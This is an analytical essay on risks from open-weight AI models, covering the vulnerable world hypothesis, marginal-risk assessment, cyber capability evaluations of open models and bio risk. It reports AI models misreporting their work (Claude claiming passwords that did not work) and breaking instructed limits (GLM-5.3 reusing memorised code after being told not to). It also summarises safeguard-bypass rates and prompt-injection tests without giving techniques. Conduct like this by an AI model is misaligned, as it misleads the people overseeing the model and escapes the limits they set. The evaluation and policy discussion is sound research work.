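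A simplified example with invented numbers shows why capability matters. Suppose a state laboratory has a 90% chance of completing each step of an attack, and 10,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance. If the attack takes six steps and everyone tries, the laboratory succeeds about half the time, while the amateurs average 0.01 successes between them. If it takes two steps, the laboratory succeeds 81% of the time and the amateurs average 100 successes. A model that removed four steps would help the laboratory far less than the amateurs, who would become the main danger as long as none of the remaining steps was much harder than the others.

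### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general form of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

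Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his alternative history, physicists discovered in the 1930s that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the discovery secret for long, because other scientists would have made it independently. Governments also could not have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, some of them by people who only wanted to see what would happen.

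Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely enough that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad.

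Easy nuclear bombs are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual" is enough to cause it. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual. That is far more than Righetti's estimates would suggest, though Righetti counts attempts per year at one difficult kind of attack. Bostrom's other types of vulnerability involve ordinary motives or accidents and don't require an apocalyptic residual.

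A weapon that is harder to make can be as dangerous as an easier one if it is more destructive. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use that year to make a germ that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because a single success would be enough.

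Bostrom also explains why reducing the number of malicious people might help surprisingly little. In the product, halving that number halves expected harm. But he is asking about the chance that enough attacks happen to devastate civilisation, and nobody knows how many that would take. He treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would make the difference in about one case in ten if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, or one in twenty if it covers six. He therefore suggests that halving the number might cut this risk by 5% or 10%.

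The same reasoning applies to measures that limit capability, though Bostrom does not say so here. A safeguard that stopped half of all attackers would be very useful against fraud, because each prevented crime reduces the total harm, but it would do little against a weapon that only one person needs to use.

Bostrom's general remedies are strong global governance and extremely effective policing. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck that sends video and sound to the authorities. He also discusses milder, more partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers so that nobody else would need to own a DNA-making machine. A developer that keeps a model's weights and offers the model through its own service has made much the same arrangement.

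Delaying a model's release may also have some value. Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, it is better for protective ones to arrive before the dangerous ones they protect against. This is a reply to the common objection that withholding a model is pointless because somebody else will soon publish a similar one, but it works only if people use the extra months to build defences.

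### Objections to the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson responded in November 2018, after Bostrom had circulated the paper, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson doubted the claim, made by many people in technology, that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs and computers. He had not seen anyone produce a series of data showing such a trend for any of these. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, whose model of biological attacks is described above. Sandberg had compared weapons by an index of lethality and found that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle. He had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

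This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the danger has been growing for decades, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because his claim is about a technology that nobody has found yet. In his alternative history, the data would have looked reassuring until somebody tried the experiment with the glass and the battery.

A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that the cost comparison also leaves out thieves, who do not pay what it cost to build a weapon. This matters for model weights because someone who downloads them does not pay what the model cost to train.

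Hanson also worried that policy based on very unlikely extremes would go wrong, much as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law". Strong governance has its own unlikely extremes, such as a tyranny that nobody can remove, and these are hard to weigh against the extremes it is meant to prevent. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and world governance, on the grounds that people already know them well. Hanson thought this unbalanced, since someone who looks for new benefits of governance should also look for new dangers. Surveillance might even enlarge the apocalyptic residual by radicalising some of the people being watched.

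Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His view gives no reason to think that any particular AI model is a black ball, but it does remove one general argument for openness, that society can always cope with whatever it invents because few people are malicious.

### What does one release add?

Publishing a dangerous model may add little risk, because attackers may already have something just as good. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. Suppose 100 million people could already carry out an attack with another model. Releasing a second model that taught the same thing would add almost no risk, even though the total risk would be enormous.

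Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. They were 25 authors, among them Arvind Narayanan, and several worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. They borrowed from threat modelling, the method that computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Their procedure has six steps:

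1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, describes how somebody would carry it out, and says who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Phishing and disinformation, for instance, were common before anybody could download a language model.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing sexual images of children.
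4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that already exists, whereas a flood of AI-generated abuse images might overwhelm the police.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. They may improve old defences or build new ones, sometimes with the same open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

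The second and third steps estimate the product without the release, and the fourth and fifth estimate how the release changes it. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, but not that the six were wrong. They thought the debate had been so bitter because researchers had been answering different parts of the question and treating their answers as rival conclusions.

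Kapoor and colleagues then made preliminary assessments of two kinds of misuse. The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers already had good tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. Companies could run the same tools on their own code and fix the flaws first. A closed service would not clearly have been safer, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a security engineer. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

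The second was sexual images of real people altered without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had created more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But once somebody had fine-tuned an open image model and shared it, people with no skill could produce images of a particular person. Users could easily get around any built-in restrictions, and some of the models ran on a phone. There were already real victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the available defences weak. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general models, and recommended action against versions tailored to making such images and against the distribution of the images.

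The product helps to explain the difference. Skilled attackers looking for software flaws already had tools, and the same technology helped defenders. With sexual images, plenty of people were willing to make them, but many lacked the skill, so removing that obstacle had a large effect. Victims had nothing comparable to a software patch.

Both findings date from February 2024. Kapoor and colleagues said that the reassuring finding assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so anyone who cites the finding today has to recheck those assumptions.

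They also said clearly that the framework cannot be used to decide whether to publish a model. It provides no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, or to count what the world loses when a developer withholds a model. It covers only risks that people have already thought of. They left out scenarios in which an AI system takes over, which they called speculative.

### Compared with what?

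A release's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including existing technology such as web search, and release of the same model through a closed service. When the baseline is a closed service, they insist that the assessor examine how well its safeguards work, since researchers have repeatedly got around such safeguards.

A test from August 2025 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI measured how well they could answer practical questions about biological work that could be misused. As Zhang recounts, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models already available from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, and the best models in the test came within five points of estimated human expert performance. Gpt-oss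 therefore added very little to what other open models already offered, but all these open models together might have added a lot compared with a world in which nobody could download a model with near-expert performance.

Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, agree that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. But they note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

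### "Everyone else is doing it"

David Krueger, the professor who told Canadian legislators that tests cannot show an AI system to be safe, rejects the whole idea in his newsletter, The Real AI. He criticizes companies that build dangerous systems and excuse themselves by pointing to their rivals, but his argument applies equally to companies that publish such systems.

He asks readers to imagine a laboratory that experiments on making viruses more dangerous, with security so poor that each month it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic. Its staff could not justify this by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless, because other people's recklessness is rarely an excuse for endangering lives. He knows of no other safety-critical industry that reasons this way. He also thinks this reasoning undermines cooperation. Developers ought to agree not to create unacceptable risks, and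 a standard that compares each of them with the others treats their failure to agree as inevitable.

The moral point is sound, but the laboratory is a poor example of low marginal risk. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them. The second adds ten percentage points, which is enough marginal risk to reject it. A second copy of a dangerous recipe adds much less risk, because an attacker who has one copy gains little from another. Krueger's example does apply to people who invoke marginal risk without calculating it.

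His argument about small steps is better. A company whose next model would add too much risk can instead release two smaller improvements that each pass the test. The problem gets worse with many companies. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, the total rises by ten points a month, though no single company does anything that looks alarming.

Krueger had also suggested that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be between a third and a tenth of the total. A reader disputed this with an example. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and has a 10% chance of having made the system safe enough. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that at least one developer succeeds, multiplied by 90%. With three developers,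 the chance that all fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The reader is right that the third developer adds less than three percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total. Krueger conceded that his estimate was too simple and works better for small risks. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 percentage points, nearly a third of the total.

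Yet the correction strengthens his case against relying on marginal risk. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 2.88 percentage points, but if all three stopped, it would fall by 89.28. The three marginal risks add up to less than nine points, so most of the danger is missing from the developers' individual assessments. Similarly, if three companies publish equally dangerous open-weight models in the same month, each can show that its own made little difference.

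### Why the baseline is hard to give up

People who defend the use of marginal risk reply that nobody can judge a release without a baseline. If the only test were whether a malicious person could learn something harmful from it, a search engine or a university library would fail. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that considering marginal risk keeps restrictions in proportion to the danger. A rule that forbids a model because of information anyone can find in a library takes the model away from honest users and delays an attacker by only an afternoon.

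But that edition also warns that small marginal risks can add up, which it calls a "boiling frog" scenario. In a hypothetical example, regulators allow any release that raises total risk by no more than 10% above its level after the previous release. Even if every release complied, risk could reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty.

The remedy proposed in 2025 was to fix a level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk, to give a stable point of comparison. Better defences could also keep marginal risk low as models improve, since they reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. Bengio and colleagues repeated the warning about accumulation in 2026. Tse and colleagues included it in their own framework and want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the point at which they should withhold a model.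 Z.AI's endorsement of this is notable because it publishes open-weight models itself and would benefit from a moving baseline.

The two sides are partly answering different people's questions. A company acting alone can change only its own release, so the marginal figure is the right measure of its decision's effect. It may still have a duty not to take part in something reckless, as Krueger says, but it should not expect holding back to prevent much harm. A government that can bind every developer in its territory, or a group of companies that can make an agreement, controls many releases and should compare the world with all of them to the world without them. But if the strongest open models come from abroad, a national ban changes the total risk only a little, and its supporters have to argue that other countries would follow.

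## What have open models changed for cyberattackers and defenders?

Kapoor and colleagues reported their reassuring finding about software flaws in February 2024, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Besides finding flaws, some models can now write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants, and some can move through a company's network from one machine to the next.

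On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. Anthropic did not sell it to the public. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected such models to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The value of this head start therefore depended on how soon anyone could download an equally capable model.

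### How far behind are the open models?

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each one, AISI looked for a closed model that had performed about equally well and counted the months between the two release dates.

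Its main test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI graded the tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

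AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts inside the network and has 32 steps to complete, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months before and which was not among the best closed models even then.

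AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed models by four to seven months. It had earlier put the lag at six to ten months, based on its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

The open models were also much cheaper to run:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
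| One task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One task that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The prices per task are the fairer comparison, because a run that stalls early costs little but also achieves little. These prices matter to criminals who attack many victims and expect most attempts to fail. However, AISI used the developers' advertised prices and ran the open models on other companies' machines, so real costs may differ.

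AISI acknowledges that its simulated network has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there is little evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded bank. AISI puts less weight on the seven-month figure because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long task. AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

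The estimate is also based on past progress. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and agreed with AISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities, a lag of four months, and with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. In May, CAISI had put V4-Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks. Open models may therefore be closer to the leading models in hacking than in most other areas.

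One possible reason for the narrowing is imitation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it is right, withholding a model like Mythos Preview from the public also keeps it from imitators. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, expects the American lead to last because, he says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier.

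### From finding a flaw to using it

A lag in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability can be at any one time. CAISI measured that difference with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It scores points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to taking full control. CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult security puzzles.

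| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | CTF-Archive puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |

CAISI turned off the closed models' external safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers of OpenAI and Anthropic get only the safeguarded versions, but an attacker with no special access could use GLM-5.2's full capabilities. The table therefore understates how useful GLM-5.2 was to such an attacker compared with the closed models.

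Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's earlier report had GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so differences of two or three points between reports mean little.) The counts of finished exploits are more informative than the scores. The most dangerous result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved it for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average. At the time, K3 could do much of the work of building an exploit but could not finish one.

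On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack.

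Even a one-in-ten success rate is useful to a criminal who can attack many networks. If the chance really were 10% each time, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have about a 65% chance of getting into at least one. The same rate is less useful to a spy who wants one particular company's secrets, because each failed attempt may alert the company.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model and that every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the expensive first stage. 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits. Such a large gain from post-training alone suggests that a model's abilities at release are a poor guide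 to what a skilled team could later do with its weights. However, Z.ai knows its model better than any outsider does and has more computing power than most.

Fasano and colleagues studied GLM-5.3 in September and concluded that the models Anthropic had been expecting since April "have now arrived". They wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building exploits from start to finish without help. They also reported that CAISI's 17 September assessment ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

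A test by the security company Irregular produced more modest results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of the scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but Irregular had already seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) says that GLM-5.3 still trails the leaders. Both descriptions can be true, because the leaders had also improved since April and because a model that is good at exploits may be less good at long operations.

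Irregular also found that memorisation may have inflated some scores. In another test, it planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot what has changed, but this helps much less with a flaw that was always there, because there is no clean version to compare it with. Closed models also used memorised code, so this casts more doubt on the test than on the comparison between open and closed models.

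Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open model than GLM-5.3, in October and published its weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, against 33% for its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training data. K3's failure to finish an exploit is therefore outdated evidence of what open models cannot do.

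### How often do the safeguards work?

Fasano and colleagues tested whether someone with bad intentions could get GLM-5.3 to help. Using simple techniques, they got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what attackers can do, but that defenders can benefit from it too.

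Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding because it sells closed models and Z.ai competes with it at a lower price. Anthropic's researchers also designed the test, in which the company's own product performed perfectly. Z.ai describes its precautions differently. In a news report on the launch, Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

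The government testers, who sell no models, got results that support Anthropic's. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks without saying that the purpose was criminal. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. No independent tester has confirmed Anthropic's claim that its own safeguards held completely, so the contrast with Claude is less reliable than the finding about GLM-5.3.

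These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context. A model that refuses only when users admit to bad intentions won't stop criminals who hide their intentions.

The exact failure rate matters less for an open model than for a closed one, because people who run the weights themselves can remove the safeguards anyway. But at failure rates of 64% to 100%, even attackers who didn't know how to alter a model could usually get past its safeguards.

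### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these tests is evidence of a real attack. The best-documented attacks in which AI did most of the work used a closed model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign. It also found that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

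The known cases with open models are less impressive. In 2023, criminals were selling access to WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails and malware, whose maker said it was built on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian state hackers known as APT28. Once on a victim's computer, LameHug used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models to write commands for gathering information. The hackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face instead of running the model themselves, so the company could have cut them off.

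This record shows that closed release did not keep capable models from criminals and spies. It does not show that criminals prefer closed models, because misuse of open models is harder to observe. Anthropic could see the attacks made with Claude and ban the accounts, but no one can do this when a gang runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips. Investigators might find the stolen data and never learn which model the thieves used.

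Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy makes open models attractive to criminals. He thinks no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a model that is brilliant at exploits changes less than one that is fairly good at everything and that nobody else can monitor. He expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents that break into networks, stay hidden and spread with only occasional human attention. This is a forecast, but the attackers in Anthropic's two cases worked in much the same way, using models that GLM-5.2 has since overtaken in AISI's tests.

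So far, attackers' AI-made exploits and malware have been worse than you would expect from the models' test scores. Axios reported in June 2026 that those found in real attacks were often poor.

The broadest evidence comes from counts of software flaws. Security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

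That steady share is evidence against the idea that attackers now exploit every newly found flaw. But 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while the same share of the 2025 total would be about 700 at most, which suggests that the number of flaws under attack has roughly doubled. If AI had only added obscure flaws that no attacker cared about, the share would have fallen by about half. The figures do not show that attackers used AI, let alone open models, to exploit these flaws. They are also counts of flaws rather than victims, and one flaw in a popular email server can do more damage than a hundred in programs that few people use.

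### Do defenders gain as much?

Supporters of open release reply that defenders can use the same models, and that they have an advantage because they can fix a flaw permanently. Models do find many flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old.

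Both totals come from companies with a model to promote, and raw counts can mislead. According to noze, the paper behind CyberGym, a leading test of bug-finding, reported 759 program crashes that yielded only nine confirmed new flaws. A crash may be a duplicate, or a fault that no attacker could use. The figures from Glasswing and Z.ai may have passed stricter checks, but comparing them doesn't show which model is the better defender.

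Smaller comparisons suggest that an open model can do ordinary defensive work about as well as a closed one. When the security company Semgrep tested models on spotting one common kind of flaw, the open model GLM-5.2 scored about 39% and Claude Code scored 32% to 37%, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Axios reports that researchers could already find many of the flaws Mythos found without such a model, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. These reports weaken the case for alarm about open models, but they also suggest that keeping Mythos private protected less than Anthropic hoped.

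Z.ai argued at the launch of GLM-5.3 that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to the customers of a few companies. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never get an invitation to something like Project Glasswing. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that other defenders hold source code, logs or reports of unfixed flaws that they cannot send to an outside company. An open model suits them, although they must handle monitoring and access control themselves.

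Defenders also run into safeguards meant to stop attackers. Hugging Face reportedly used an open Chinese model to investigate an intrusion into its own systems after closed models had refused to help. An investigator has to examine malicious code and reconstruct what the intruder did, and a filter can flag this work as preparation for an attack. This is only one case, however, and closed developers can also address the problem by loosening restrictions for customers they have checked. In June 2026, OpenAI made its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive.

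A defender who uses an AI agent also runs the risk that the agent will obey instructions an attacker has hidden in an email or document. CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with publicly known attacks. The model also withstood more of CAISI's custom-made attacks than other open models did, though fewer than the closed American models did.

When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach the right answer. A security team that lets an AI agent work on its live systems needs to know that the agent will stay within set limits even when breaking them would get the job done faster.

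The larger problem is that finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher if the list is slow to record fixes. But AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than the maintainers' work of checking each report, writing a fix that breaks nothing else and publishing it.

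Publishing a fix starts another race, between attackers and the users who need to install it. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and work out how to attack people who have not yet updated. ExploitBench tests almost exactly this skill by giving the model a vulnerable program and its patch. A model that scores well could turn many published fixes into attacks on people who are slow to update. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software would increase.

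Wide access therefore helps some defenders much more than others. A company that controls its own software, such as a large cloud provider, can quickly find a flaw, fix it and update every machine. A hospital with old equipment depends on the manufacturer for the fix and on its own overworked staff to install it. One specialist quoted by SecureWorld expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most harm to devices such as old security cameras, door controls and heating systems, which their owners seldom update and sometimes do not know they have.

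### What a few months are worth

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, after a short delay for safety checks. If Fasano and colleagues are right that the two models have similar strengths, defenders had less than five months before a comparable model was openly available. That would be close to the short end of AISI's range, and it would partly answer the question AISI left open in July about whether open models would make the same jump that closed models made in April 2026. If Irregular's more modest result is closer to the truth, defenders had somewhat longer.

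Organisations that can act quickly can use those months to search their own code with the stronger model before anyone attacks it with a weaker one. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve basic security and adopt AI-assisted defences. But only people with access to the stronger model get this head start. Between April and August, people outside Project Glasswing gained protection only where a participant fixed software they used and they installed the fix.

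A lag also cannot help with equipment that nobody will ever update. If a factory's control system will still have the same flaw in ten years, the factory is no safer if attackers get a capable open model in December instead of August. Its owner has to disconnect the system, replace it or block attacks before they reach it, and few organisations finish such work in half a year.

Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That has held for the defenders that Anthropic and OpenAI choose to give access. Other defenders get the strongest freely available model on the same day as attackers, and they may have to wait for a maintenance window to apply fixes, while attackers can act immediately.

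## What have AI models changed for the risk of biological weapons?

Biology is the hardest case for the view that misuse comes from people and that society should fight it where people act, because a new disease has no equivalent of a software fix. A software fix protects customers from a flaw as soon as they install it.

### Why a few attackers could be enough

A fraudster has to deceive each victim, so the amount of fraud depends heavily on the number of fraudsters. But a contagious disease spreads without further effort after its release, so one small group could in principle do as much harm as a thousand. Pinker's point that few people want to kill strangers is much less reassuring here, because the harm term in the product of ability, willingness, success and harm could be enormous.

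Defence is also slow, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026 on open-weight models. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. He was answering an open letter in which technology companies argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

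Amodei's company sells closed models, although he says in the same statement that he does not want to ban open ones. His point about speed is hard to dispute. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was a record, but the disease had already killed more than a million people. AI might speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and distribution took most of the time.

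The other half of the argument, that models will make attacks easy, is less certain. Amodei writes of "sufficiently capable" models and leaves open whether any existing model qualifies. He wants developers to test models before release to settle such questions. Those tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but they reveal little about the other side of the comparison, how fast a country can vaccinate its population.

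### Planning an attack on paper

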